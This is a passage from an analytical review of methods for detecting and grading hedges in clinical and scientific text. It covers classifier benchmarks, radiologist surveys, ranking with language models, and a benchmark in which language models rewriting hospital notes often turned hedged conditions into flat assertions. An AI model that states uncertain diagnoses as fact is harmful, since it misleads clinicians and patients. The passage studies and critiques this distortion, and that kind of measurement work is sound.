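When the researchers trained and tested the program on different portions of BioScope's abstracts, it found cues with a precision of 90.8 per cent, a recall of 79.8 per cent and an F1 of 84.8 per cent. Scopes were harder, and the program got every word right in 77.1 per cent of them when given the human-marked cues and in 65.6 per cent when it found the cues itself. The two student annotators had agreed on cue and scope together at an F1 of 60.7 per cent in the same abstracts. The measures differ, but the program's errors seem to be in a range where trained people also disagree.

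Scope scores depend heavily on whether researchers count individual words or complete scopes. As a baseline, Morante and Daelemans marked a fixed number of words after each cue, equal to the average length of a scope. This baseline had an F1 of 69.6 per cent on individual words but got only 3.2 per cent of scopes completely right. The share of completely correct scopes is more useful to an auditor who needs to know which claim a hedge weakens, because scopes that stop in the wrong place can still produce a high word-level score.

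### Fine-tuned transformers

A transformer is a neural network that represents each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words around it, so the "or" between two diagnoses can get a different representation from the "or" in a list of cell types. Developers first train the network on large amounts of unlabelled text. To make an assertion classifier, researchers then add a final layer that outputs a label and train the whole network further on annotated examples.

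Kocaman and colleagues used BioBERT, a transformer with extra training on biomedical text, to assign one of the i2b2 assertion labels to a medical problem, given the problem and the text around it. They compared it with several other methods on the i2b2 test set. They work for John Snow Labs, which sells clinical language software, and most of the systems that did well are the company's own.

| System | Method | Overall | "Possible" |
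|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned language model | 0.962 | 0.759 |
| BioBERT | Fine-tuned transformer classifier | 0.957 | 0.787 |
| AssertionDL | Smaller neural network | 0.907 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted language model | 0.901 | 0.692 |
| ContextualAssertion | Trigger rules, three labels only | 0.883 | 0.708 |
| Amazon's service | Commercial | 0.839 | 0.659 |
| Microsoft's service | Commercial | 0.727 | 0.583 |

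Kocaman and colleagues call the overall figures accuracy, but their table lists them as weighted averages. The table does not name the measure for individual labels, which is probably F1.

The overall column barely reflects the weakness on "possible" because the label is so rare. If BioBERT scored zero on "possible" and its other scores stayed the same, its average would still be about 0.92, higher than GPT-4o's. Its score on "possible" is 0.787, the best in the comparison. If its precision and recall are equal, it would miss about 139 of the 652 problems labeled "possible" and wrongly apply the label to about as many others.

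That is still better than the 57.9 per cent that Kim and colleagues' 2011 system scored, though their system was tested on the larger version of the test set. Kocaman and colleagues also quote scores of 0.786 and 0.763 on "possible" that other researchers published for similar transformers, which gives the vendor's result some outside support.

The trigger rules scored 0.708 on "possible", higher than GPT-4o, but this probably overstates their accuracy. Kocaman and colleagues list 3,377 test problems for the rules, which is exactly the number labelled absent, possible or associated with someone else, so the test seems to have left out the 8,622 problems labelled present. Those problems could have revealed the most common error in ClinicalBench, which is labelling a present condition as possible because of a nearby hedge.

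Kocaman and colleagues also tested the commercial services differently. Each service selects which conditions to label, so they could score it only on the conditions that the i2b2 annotations also included.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* that there was no clear evidence that statistical methods outperform ConText. The BioBERT scores are reasonable evidence that a trained transformer is better at identifying the "possible" category in notes like those it was trained on. They don't show which method is better at a new hospital, because all the training and test notes came from the same collection.

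### Language models as assertion classifiers

A language model can do the same task by writing the label as text. Kocaman and colleagues gave GPT-4o definitions of the six assertion labels, one worked example and the passage to classify.

This is a weak test of what prompting can achieve. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger. It also had to work from the disguised notes, which the locally run systems did not. The prompt included an instruction to choose "the most confident" assertion if several applied. This could lead a model to choose "present" over "possible", and Kocaman and colleagues did not report trying the prompt without it.

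They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion adjustable parameters, on the i2b2 training notes. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This reduces the computation needed and the risk that the model will memorise a small training set.

The model did better when the researchers renamed the label "present" as "confirmed" and described each label in the prompt. It did worse when they gave it the whole document, so they supplied only the two sentences before and after the target.

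The fine-tuned Llama had the highest overall score, 0.962, but it led BioBERT only because the researchers left out the 148 "conditional" problems when they scored Llama. They kept those problems for BioBERT, which did poorly on them. Recalculated without that label, BioBERT's average is also 0.962. On "possible", BioBERT scored almost three points higher than Llama.

BioBERT also needs much less computing power. It classified 100 problems in about 5 seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas Llama took 294 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. For an auditor who only wants an assertion label for each condition in ordinary hospital notes, these results favour the smaller model.

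### From one kind of writing to another

All the scores so far for trained detectors come from tests on the same kind of text as the training examples. Morante and Daelemans also trained their program only on abstracts and tested it on BioScope's full papers and radiology reports.

| Test text | Cues (F1) | Complete scopes, human-marked cues | Complete scopes, program's own cues |
|---|---|---|---|
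| Abstracts | 84.8% | 77.1% | 65.6% |
| Full papers | 71.6% | 47.9% | 35.9% |
| Radiology reports | 41.9% | 60.6% | 26.2% |

The program did worse on radiology reports mainly because it missed cues. When it marked a hedge, it was still usually right (88.1 per cent precision), but it missed nearly three-quarters of the hedging words (recall dropped to 27.5 per cent). An audit based on it would make radiologists seem far more certain than they are.

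Vincze and colleagues concluded that cues are much easier to detect in clinical documents than in scientific ones, because words that can signal doubt usually do so in clinical documents. The program failed on radiology reports because it was trained on biology abstracts, where "or" is seldom a hedge. In the radiology reports, "or" makes up about a quarter of the cues, and the program recognised fewer than 1 per cent of those uses.

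The program also lacked some of the radiologists' vocabulary. Thirty-five of the cues in the radiology reports never occur in the abstracts. The program found no complete scopes for "rule out" or "consistent with", and hardly any for "evaluate for". It handled familiar words about as well in the reports as in the abstracts, getting 91 per cent of the scopes of "suggest" right in the reports and 92 per cent in the abstracts. For "may", it got 80 and 81 per cent.

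A plain list of hedging words did better than the trained classifier on radiology reports, with an F1 of 50.6 per cent, but scored 22 points lower on abstracts. Morante and Daelemans then combined the two by marking every word on the list as a hedge and using the classifier for the rest. This raised the F1 on radiology reports to 60.3 per cent but lowered it on abstracts from 84.8 to 74.1 per cent, largely because the combined system wrongly marked 938 uses of "or" as hedges.

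When the genre changes, a list of speculative phrases is easier to repair than a trained classifier. Someone who notices that the list lacks "evaluate for" can add it in a minute, whereas a classifier generally needs new labelled examples. Finding missing phrases requires reading a sample of the new text in full, because checking only the sentences the detector flags would not reveal the ones it missed.

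How well a detector transfers on negation is a poor guide to how well it will transfer on hedges. Morante and Daelemans trained the same kind of system on abstracts to find the scope of negation. Using cues it detected itself, that system scored about 4 points higher on radiology reports than on abstracts, while the hedge detector scored 39 points lower. Doctors and biologists use much the same words to negate statements, but they hedge with different ones.

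Detectors can also lose accuracy when they are moved to a different hospital or specialty. Stinard tested the ClinicalBench program at a single hospital and, citing earlier work on moving such software between sites, says precision would probably fall by 10 to 20 percentage points elsewhere, but did not measure this. Kocaman and colleagues report that their company's model for general clinical notes scored 0.86 on "possible", while its model for cancer scored 0.77 and its model for menopause 0.52. These gaps may reflect differences in the amount of training data as well as in the difficulty of the language, but they are large enough that an auditor would need new human labels for each specialty before trusting a detector's count of hedges.

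## Can a hedge be turned into a degree of certainty?

Suppose a radiologist writes "most likely pneumonia" and a language model changes it to "pneumonia cannot be excluded". Both phrases contain a hedge, so a detector labels both as speculative, and an audit that relies on those labels finds no change. To measure how much certainty each phrase expresses, an auditor has to give them different values, and readers have to roughly agree on those values.

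### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Readers agree fairly well on whether a report is uncertain at all. Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, asked two radiologists to judge whether each report's writer was expressing uncertainty, without giving them a list of words to look for. On the 452 reports both read, their kappa was 0.67. A program that searched for published uncertainty terms matched the first reader with an F1 of 0.90 and the second with an F1 of 0.77. The second reader saw no uncertainty in about a third of the reports the program flagged.

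Callen and colleagues then ran the program on 642,569 reports. The share of reports containing an uncertainty term ranged from 20 to 55 per cent across individual radiologists. Years of experience did not explain the difference, and subspecialty did not fully explain it, because radiologists within the same subspecialty also differed. A count of hedged reports therefore reflects both doubt about patients and the radiologists' writing habits.

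The number of hedges in a sentence is only a rough guide to how certain it sounds. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, had people rate how certain scientific findings sounded and compared the ratings with the number of hedges. The correlation was 0.55, so the hedge count accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in the ratings. One of their examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", leaves the causal claim unresolved but contains no word from their hedge list.

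### Asking radiologists what a phrase means

The most direct way to grade a phrase is to ask the people who write it. Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues, in *How certain are radiologists*, surveyed radiologists at a large teaching hospital, and 54 of 107 replied. They rated 26 phrases from 1 (under 10 per cent probability) to 5 (over 90 per cent), with 2, 3 and 4 meaning about 25, 50 and 75 per cent. These are some of the results:

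| Phrase | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| "consistent with" | 4.60 | 0.66 |
| "most likely" | 4.49 | 0.55 |
| "likely" | 3.67 | 0.52 |
| "may represent" | 3.07 | 0.46 |
| "possibly" | 2.77 | 0.61 |
| "unlikely" | 1.84 | 0.37 |
| "not excluded" | 1.56 | 0.74 |

Lakhani and colleagues conclude that radiologists are fairly consistent when using a five-point scale. The average ratings form a sensible order, but "not excluded" had the widest spread of all 26 phrases. Its average was 1.56. If every radiologist had rated it 1 or 2, the standard deviation would have been about 0.50. The published figure is larger, so some must have rated it higher. Assuming that nobody went above 3, the published figures imply that about 59 per cent chose 1, 26 per cent chose 2 and 15 per cent chose 3. On that estimate, about one radiologist in seven takes "not excluded" to mean an even chance.

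Group averages vary less than individual answers. Individuals ranked the phrases very differently in *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer centre, but radiologists and the doctors who receive their reports gave "suggestive of" almost the same average rank (7.8 and 7.59).

Researchers can still disagree about whether two phrases are equivalent. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, present "consistent with" and "likely represents" as expressing roughly the same confidence. In the survey by Lakhani and colleagues, "consistent with" and "likely" are almost a full step apart. An auditor would therefore mark a swap between them as a change in certainty when using the survey values, but not when following Jeong and colleagues.

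### Two readers, opposite verdicts

An invented example shows what this variation can do to an audit.

> Source: "Atelectasis at the left base; pneumonia cannot be excluded."
>
> Rewrite: "Atelectasis at the left base; pneumonia is less likely."

The claim to score is that the patient has pneumonia. Suppose everyone takes "less likely" to mean 0.25, its value in a standard scale that Lakhani and colleagues quote. Reader A is one of the radiologists who would rate "cannot be excluded" at under 10 per cent, and Reader B is one of those who would call it an even chance.

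| | "cannot be excluded" | "less likely" | δ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.20 | Inflation |
| Reader B | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Deflation |
| Average of the two | 0.275 | 0.25 | −0.025 | Almost no change |

The audit's verdict depends entirely on whose reading it uses, and averaging the two readings produces a verdict that neither reader would give. Reporting the split would be more informative. Using the proportions estimated from the survey, about 59 per cent of radiologists would see inflation, 26 per cent no change and 15 per cent deflation.

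### A spread instead of a number

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, account for this variation by representing each phrase as a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1. They argue that a single number misleads because one person may use "high confidence" for anything from 80 to 100 per cent, and other people may have a different range in mind.

For radiology, they used a survey of 142 radiologists and fitted a beta distribution to the answers for each phrase. A beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Wang and colleagues chose the pair that reproduces the average and the variance of the answers, using

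average = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), variance = *ab* ÷ [(*a* + *b*)² (*a* + *b* + 1)].

Their example curve for "maybe" has *a* = *b* = 2. Its average is 0.5, its standard deviation is about 0.22, and 31 per cent of the probability lies below 0.25 or above 0.75. An auditor who records "maybe" as 0.5 discards this information about the spread.

With distributions of readers' ratings, an auditor can estimate the chance that a reader would rate the rewrite as more certain than the source. Ideally, the same people should rate both phrases. Someone who gives "possibly" a high value may also give "likely" a high value, so drawing the two values independently could make readers seem more divided about the change than they are.

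The certainty readers assign to a phrase also differs from how often the phrase is right. Wang and colleagues compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with reports of CT scans taken within 12 hours, using the more detailed CT scans as the standard. Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about infection, so the same "likely" can correspond to different rates of disease for different findings.

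### Ranking 42 hedges with language models

Experts had rated individual phrases inconsistently, so Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) replaced direct ratings with comparisons by language models in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*. They used Lunguage, a set of 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which annotators had already marked each finding as definitive or tentative. From these reports they took 2,066 tentative findings, each paired with the sentence that contains it.

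They first prompted Google's Gemini model to extract the words that expressed doubt about each finding. They checked by hand the 568 cases where it returned more than one phrase for a finding. They kept the 42 phrases that appeared at least ten times. The most common were "or" (373 times), "likely" (239), "may" (215), "suggesting" (74) and "cannot be excluded" (71).

Forty-two phrases make 861 pairs. For each pair, the researchers drew ten sets of example sentences, hid the name of the finding, and asked four language models which sentence expressed more certainty that the finding was present. They fed the 34,440 answers into TrueSkill, a system for rating players of competitive games. Every phrase starts with a rating of 25. It gains points when a model picks it as the more certain, and gains more if the other phrase had the higher rating. The final ratings ran from 7.07 for "less likely"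 to 43.44 for "most likely".

The ranking is stable, since using half as many comparisons produced almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.996), but that does not make it accurate. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models samples from known probability distributions and had them choose a description such as "very likely". The models generally made the same choices when they saw the same samples again, but those choices did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities. Translating numbers into words is a different task from comparing two phrases, so this result does not refute the ranking, but it is a reason to check it against human judgments.

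Rabaey and colleagues checked the ranking by having two radiologists and four other doctors each judge 50 pairs of phrases. On average, the doctors agreed with the ranking on 78 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement ranged from 66 per cent for one general practitioner to 86 per cent for a specialist in internal medicine.

The published agreement among the judges looks too high. Rabaey and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 for the four models, which agreed on about 86.5 per cent of comparisons. With only two options, chance agreement is at least 50 per cent, so kappa cannot exceed (0.865 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.73. Their Krippendorff's alpha of 0.722 is within this limit, and the 0.86 is probably raw agreement. If the kappa of 0.72 they report for the six doctors is also raw agreement, the figure corrected for chance is only about 0.44.

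#### From ranks to probabilities

A phrase can mean different things in different sentences, so the researchers also rated each of the 2,066 sentences. Each sentence starts with a rating of 25 and is compared with the phrase whose rating is closest. The models judge which of the two is more certain, the sentence's rating is updated, and it is compared with another closely rated phrase. This repeats until the sentence's rank has held steady for ten rounds, up to a maximum of 100 rounds. The process cost about 4.5 cents per sentence.

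To convert ratings into probabilities, two radiologists read ten sentences containing "less likely" and ten containing "most likely", and placed each on a scale from certainly absent to certainly present. Their averages were 0.170 and 0.839. Rabaey and colleagues then drew an S-shaped curve through those two points:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.089(μ − 24.89))),

where μ is the rating. A sentence with a rating of 30 gets a probability of 0.61.

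Only the two anchor values come from people. The rest depend on the assumption that equal gaps in rating correspond to equal steps along the curve, and TrueSkill does not guarantee this. If the models almost always pick "likely" over "may", the two ratings will move far apart even if readers think the difference is small. The order of the phrases is therefore better supported than the probabilities. The anchors are also open to dispute, as the radiologists' 0.17 for "less likely" is below the 0.25 in the standard scale. (Using 0.17 in the pneumonia example would leave the two readers' verdicts as far apart as before.)

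Scoring sentences captures differences that a phrase list would miss. A poster by Rabaey and colleagues gives two examples with the cue "suggesting". "No radiographic findings suggesting pneumonia" has a probability of 0.102, and "The lungs remain hyperinflated, suggesting chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" has a probability of 0.508.

The scale runs from certainly absent to certainly present, so it measures something slightly different from commitment, and a firm denial gets a low score. If a model changes "pneumonia is unlikely", at 0.15, to "there is no pneumonia", at 0, the score falls even though the rewrite is more certain than the source. An auditor has to notice that the claim is negative and score the absence of pneumonia instead. That score rises from 0.85 to 1.

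#### What the report leaves unsaid

Rabaey and colleagues also address what they call implicit uncertainty. A radiologist may write "congestive heart failure" without mentioning an enlarged heart, and a reader can't tell whether the heart was normal or the radiologist was being brief. For 14 common diagnoses, clinicians on the team listed the findings they would expect to see more than 80 per cent of the time. A program then adds those findings to any report that states the diagnosis. It does not mark findings as absent when a report rules out the diagnosis, because "no pneumonia" does not imply "no opacity". If an addition contradicts the original report, the program keeps the original. Across the dataset, it added 4,761 findings to the original 14,049.

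Each added finding is given the same probability as its diagnosis. If heart failure has a probability of 0.8, so does the enlarged heart, although Rabaey and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor might be surer of one than of the other. An auditor could use the lists to decide whether an enlarged heart mentioned in a rewrite is an invention or a reasonable inference. These probabilities don't measure expressed certainty, because the radiologist wrote nothing about the heart. The method also doesn't cover doubt that isn't put into words, as in the i2b2 notes where a diagnosis is uncertain because a blood test is still pending.

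### Rating whole findings

Another approach is to skip the phrases and ask people how certain a whole statement sounds. Pei and Jurgens did this for 2,200 scientific findings from news stories and the abstracts of papers. Their annotators rated each finding on a six-point scale and, in a separate round, judged whether it was certain or uncertain in each of six respects:

| Aspect | What may be uncertain | Example of uncertainty |
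|---|---|---|
| Number | A quantity | "approximately 250 individuals participated in this study" |
| Extent | A proportion or the size of a change | "This bridge is mainly composed of agate" |
| Probability | Whether something happens or is linked to something else | "This medicine could possibly cure cancer" |
| Condition | A requirement for the finding to hold | "Cancer could be cured if the medicine can be made shelf-stable" |
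| Framing | How the authors present their conclusion | "We suspect A has effects on B" |
| Suggestion | What people should do next | "Patients probably need more medicine to cure this disease" |

Of these aspects, doubt about probability or suggestion went with much lower overall certainty ratings, whereas doubt about number or extent made little difference. Changing "approximately 250" to "250" removes a hedge, but most readers would barely notice a change in certainty. An audit that counted this the same as removing "possibly" would exaggerate the problem.

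Agreement between the annotators reached an alpha of 0.67 on the six-point scale and averaged 0.57 across the six aspects. They had an hour of training and four rounds of practice and discussion, and Pei and Jurgens kept only those who did well on a test set. Both alphas come from the first 1,000 findings, which each had at least two ratings. Judging by the label counts, the other 1,200 findings seem to have had only one annotator per task, so the later labels are probably less reliable.

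Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, used a simpler scale: uncertain, somewhat uncertain, somewhat certain and certain. Online workers with a degree in the relevant field rated 1,600 findings, half taken from papers and half the same findings as reported in news stories or tweets. The average correlation between annotators was 0.44, with 0.48 in medicine and biology, 0.42 in computer science and 0.38 in psychology. The average kappa was only 0.20. Kappa here counts "certain" versus "somewhat certain" as a complete disagreement, whereas the correlation is higher when annotators put findings in a similar order.

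Training alone may not explain the difference between 0.67 and 0.44. Pei and Jurgens chose their first 1,000 findings to include many with at least one hedge, and people agree more easily when the examples differ widely. Most of the findings that Wührl and colleagues used were fairly certain. Ordinary rewrites tend to stay close to their sources, so they may be just as hard to tell apart.

### How fine a scale the agreement allows

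The number of levels in a scale can change a study's result. Wührl and colleagues used a four-point scale and found that 60 per cent of findings changed level between the paper and the public report. When they merged the four levels into two, 15 per cent of the certain findings became uncertain and 13 per cent of the uncertain ones became certain. Most of the changes were therefore between neighbouring levels, where annotators are least reliable.

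Two standard formulas give a rough idea of how many levels readers can support. If the agreement between individual readers is *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* readers is

*R* = *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

The average can then separate (4√(*R* ÷ (1 − *R*)) + 1) ÷ 3 levels, according to a rule of thumb from educational testing that counts levels as separate if they are at least three standard errors apart. The table treats each published agreement figure as *r*, which is an approximation because the studies used different statistics. The last row uses the figure from Belem and colleagues, whose readers compared two texts.

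| Judgement | Agreement | Levels one reader can separate | Readers needed for three levels | Readers needed for four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens, six-point scale | 0.67 | 2.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wührl and colleagues, four-point scale | 0.44 | 1.5 | About 5 | 10 |
| Belem and colleagues, comparison of two texts | 0.25 | 1.1 | 12 | 23 |

A single trained annotator can separate about two levels of certainty, but a single online worker cannot do so reliably. Three levels are realistic with a handful of readers. An auditor comparing two texts would use firmer, unchanged and weaker as the three levels, and would need about a dozen readers per pair to tell them apart.

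Clinical work also offers some support for three levels. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, reviewers reclassified scan reports by applying fixed certainty thresholds to their wording, without looking at the scans again. The share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5 to 12.0 per cent, and the study recommends a three-level scale for routine use.

Finer scores can still be useful for averages over many claims, because random differences between readers tend to cancel out. Disagreement about a common phrase does not cancel this way, because if "cannot be excluded" appears throughout a set of reports, the value an auditor gives it will move the set's average.

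For individual claims, the evidence supports a scale with three levels: stated as fact or nearly so, probable, and no more than possible. An auditor using this scale would catch a change from "may" to "is" but not one from "likely" to "probably". In the pneumonia example, both readers would put "cannot be excluded" and "less likely" in the lowest level, so they would both find no measurable change instead of reaching opposite verdicts.

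## What do cue lists find when a language model rewrites clinical notes?

An auditor can use a cue list to compare a model's rewrite with its source, checking whether each hedged condition still has a hedge of similar strength. Du and colleagues did this with three language models and a large set of hospital documents. They report that, without special instructions, the models turned about two in five of the conditions they kept into flat assertions. The models probably drop hedges, but the true rate could be much lower, because the method may also count reworded hedges and reworded negations as flat assertions.

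### Building the benchmark

Du and colleagues took 1,200 documents from MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of 2.6 million hospital notes, and from a set of 9,523 pathology reports. They used 200 documents of each of six kinds. Three kinds are sections of discharge summaries (the assessment, the account of the hospital stay and the discharge diagnosis), two are the findings and impression sections of radiology reports, and the last is the full pathology report. The documents average 572 words, and the longest has 4,013.

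A program found 9,184 pairs in these documents, each a cue and the condition it applies to, such as "cannot be excluded" and "pulmonary embolism". Du and colleagues assigned every cue to one of five levels. They started from cues in earlier studies, read notes to find more, and settled the list with a linguist and a clinician.

| Level | Meaning | Examples of cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certainly absent | "no", "denies", "negative for" | 3,233 (35%) |
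| 2 | Probably present | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 (23%) |
| 3 | Possibly present | "may represent", "cannot be excluded" | 2,631 (29%) |
| 4 | Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 (5%) |
| 5 | Mentioned only as something to check | "rule out", "evaluate for", "?" | 706 (8%) |

The levels run from the most to the least committed wording, so a firm denial comes first. They are broad: level 3 includes both "may represent" and "cannot be excluded", which the radiologists in Lakhani and colleagues' survey rated one and a half points apart on a five-point scale.

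Du and colleagues built the extraction program from rules. With a language model in that role, they would have been testing language models against labels that a language model had produced. The program works as follows:

1. It splits the document into sentences and searches each one for cues. Each cue has a direction, as ConText's triggers do.
2. If a cue applies to a list, the program makes a pair for each item. "Negative for PE or pneumonia" gives two pairs.
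3. It uses medSpaCy to find the medical terms in the sentence, and a second tool to match them to codes in a medical thesaurus, where different names for one condition share a code.
4. It scores each term by its overlap with the text captured in the first step, its distance from the cue and its direction. The best match replaces the captured text. If nothing fits, which is common with abbreviations such as "PNA" for pneumonia, the program keeps the original capture.
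5. It keeps one pair per condition in each document. If the same words occur with several cues, it prefers the cue whose level the document otherwise lacks.

The researchers also left out documents with only one level and favoured those with the most levels. The benchmark therefore has more variety than ordinary notes, so its overall rates don't predict how often a model would distort a typical hospital's records.

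Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs from 90 documents. On average they judged the condition and cue correct in 82 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.61. If the same error rate holds throughout, about 1,650 of the 9,184 pairs contain an error. The check covered only pairs the program had found, so it does not show how many hedges the program missed. Du and colleagues report no similar check on the models' rewrites, although every result depends on reading those correctly too.

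### Two tasks, two prompts and five rates

Each model rewrote each document as a short handoff summary for the next clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient. The plain prompt described only the task, except that its patient version also asked the model to keep the meaning. The guarded prompt also told the model to use only information in the source, stay close to its meaning and level of detail, and not turn hedged statements into definite ones.

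The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. All three date from 2025, so the results do not describe the strongest models now in use.

For each pair in the source, the program searches the rewrite for the condition, by its exact words, a standardised form of them or its thesaurus code. The *target retained rate* is the share of all source pairs whose condition it finds. The other four rates are shares of those retained pairs:

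- The *uncertainty retained rate* counts pairs that keep the same level.
- The *certainty assertion rate* counts pairs that lose their cue entirely, so that the condition becomes a flat assertion.
- The *partial certainty rate* counts pairs that move towards certainty but keep some hedge, as when "possible" becomes "likely".
- The *over-hedging rate* counts pairs that move away from certainty, as when "likely" becomes "possible".

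The table shows the first three, rounded, with the plain prompt first and the guarded prompt second.

| Task | Model | Condition found | Same level | Flat assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff summary | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% |
| Handoff summary | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% |
| Handoff summary | gpt-oss-120b | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% |
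| Patient version | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% |
| Patient version | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% |
| Patient version | gpt-oss-120b | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% |

With plain prompts, the models kept the original level of certainty in 34 to 46 per cent of retained pairs and turned 38 to 45 per cent into flat assertions. Smaller shifts were rare, with partial certainty rates of 3.5 to 6.1 per cent and over-hedging rates of 1.3 to 2.2 per cent across all twelve combinations. The guarded prompt raised the share of pairs that kept their original level by 7 to 19 percentage points for every model on both tasks, but the highest share was still only 63 per cent.

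Multiplying the first two rates gives the share of all source pairs that the program found in the rewrite at their original level. This share was 11 per cent for Claude's patient versions under the plain prompt and 42 per cent for its summaries under the guarded prompt.

Much of that loss may be harmless, because a summary is supposed to leave things out and a patient version is supposed to replace medical terms. Du and colleagues interpret the low retained rate in patient versions as a sign that models cut more from them, but some of the missing conditions may be there under everyday names. If a model writes "a collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", the program finds the condition only if the thesaurus lists that phrase.

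### Can the model recognise the levels when asked?

Du and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell the levels apart when that is its only task. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash definitions of the levels and 500 snippets, 100 from each level. The model had to quote the words that showed how certain the writer was about a named condition and then choose a level. It chose the right one for 78.4 per cent of the snippets.

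The model did best on "certainly absent", with an F1 of 94.6 per cent, and worst on "possibly present", with 67.0 per cent. "Probably present" was next lowest, at 72.2 per cent. When the model was given several snippets together and also had to rank them, it put 86 per cent of the sets of two and 48 per cent of the sets of five in the right order. Random ordering would be right half the time with two snippets and once in 120 times with five.

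From this, Du and colleagues suggest that the models can recognise uncertainty well enough, and that the problem is how much weight they give it when shortening or simplifying. That is plausible, but the test was easier than the rewriting tasks because the model was given one short passage and told what to look for.

Some of the model's apparent errors may be errors in the answer key. The full cue list includes "possible" and "could be" at both level 3 and level 5. The paper's summary table puts "suspicious for" and "concerning for" at level 2, but the full list puts them at level 3. A model cannot infer from the written definitions which placement the key used.

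### What a missing cue can mean

Du and colleagues explain how their program finds a condition in a rewrite, but neither their description of the method nor their appendices explain how it decides what level of confidence the rewrite expresses. The obvious way would be to run the source cue list again. If they did that, a flat assertion in their results means only that the program found the condition without a listed cue, and the model may still have hedged in other words.

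The full list is short for this purpose, with about 90 phrases, mostly taken from the way clinicians write. It contains "may be", "may represent" and "may reflect" but not "may have". "You may have pneumonia" is about the most natural way to give a patient that news, and with this list it would count as a flat assertion. (The summary table gives "may" on its own, which would catch it.)

The earlier example shows how far off the count could be. The rewrite changed "may represent atelectasis" to "you have a partly collapsed area in your left lung", and "pneumonia cannot be excluded" to "the doctors have not ruled out pneumonia".

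| Condition | What happened to the doubt | What the program would probably record |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | The model removed it | Condition not found, so no score |
| Pneumonia | The model kept it | Flat assertion |

The program would probably miss the atelectasis because the rewrite replaces the word with "a partly collapsed area", which is unlikely to be in the thesaurus. It would find "pneumonia", but "have not ruled out" is not on the full cue list. The summary table, however, lists "ruled out" as a cue for "certainly absent", so a program using that table might record that the patient does not have pneumonia.

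#### Negations

More than a third of the pairs are negations, and the five rates include them. "No pneumonia" expresses no doubt, so a model has no hedge to remove, but a rewrite can easily lose the cue. The full list includes "no", "denies" and "absent" but lacks "not". If a model changes "no pneumonia" to "the scan did not show pneumonia", the meaning and certainty stay the same, but a program using this list would record an unhedged mention of pneumonia.

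Du and colleagues give their rewriting results only for all levels together, so the results don't show how much this matters. Claude's summaries under the plain prompt had a certainty assertion rate of 42 per cent. If the summaries kept negated and hedged conditions equally often, 35 per cent of the retained pairs were negations. The rate among the hedged conditions would then be (0.42 − 0.35) ÷ 0.65, or about 10 per cent, if every negation lost its cue, and 0.42 ÷ 0.65, or about 65 per cent, if none did. The published figures fit both extremes, though neither is likely.

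#### No level for "certainly present"

The scale has no level for a condition that the doctor states as a fact. Plain statements contain no cue, so the program never extracts them from the source. This affects the most striking result, that distortion is overwhelmingly towards certainty. Changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" adds to the certainty assertion rate, but the reverse change adds nothing to any rate because the benchmark has no pair for it. The over-hedging rate counts only conditions that already had a cue and acquired a weaker one.

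In Claude's plain-prompt summaries, recorded shifts towards certainty outnumber shifts away from it by about 27 to 1. The ratio was about 2 to 1 when Belem and colleagues had a language-model judge compare radiology sentences with the same model's paraphrases, a method that can count shifts in both directions. The tasks differ, so the ratios are not directly comparable, but one would expect this gap if the benchmark can detect the largest changes in only one direction.

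#### Conditions that the document settles later

The benchmark's rule of one pair per condition causes another problem in long documents. Suppose an account of a hospital stay begins "admitted with possible pneumonia" and ends "cultures confirmed the pneumonia, which resolved with antibiotics". The program extracts only the first mention, because the second has no cue. A summary that reads "treated for pneumonia" would be correct, but the benchmark would count it as a flat assertion. Handoff summaries are especially likely to report how a diagnostic question was settled, because the next clinician needs to know the outcome.

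#### Pairs with no reported outcome

The four outcome rates should add up to 100 per cent, because a retained pair either keeps its level of certainty, loses its cue, or becomes more or less certain, but they add up to between 84 and 93 per cent. Du and colleagues do not account for the remaining 7 to 16 per cent, which is more than the partial shifts and over-hedged pairs combined. These pairs may be ones where a rewrite turned a possible condition into an absent one, or the reverse, since such changes do not fit neatly on a scale of certainty.

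### Correcting for hedges the list misses

The effect of missed paraphrases follows from simple arithmetic. Let *i* be the true inflation rate, meaning the share of retained conditions that really lost their hedge. The other 1 − *i* still have one. Let *r* be the share of those surviving hedges that the detector recognises. It misses the remaining 1 − *r*, and each miss looks like a flat assertion. The apparent rate *a* is therefore

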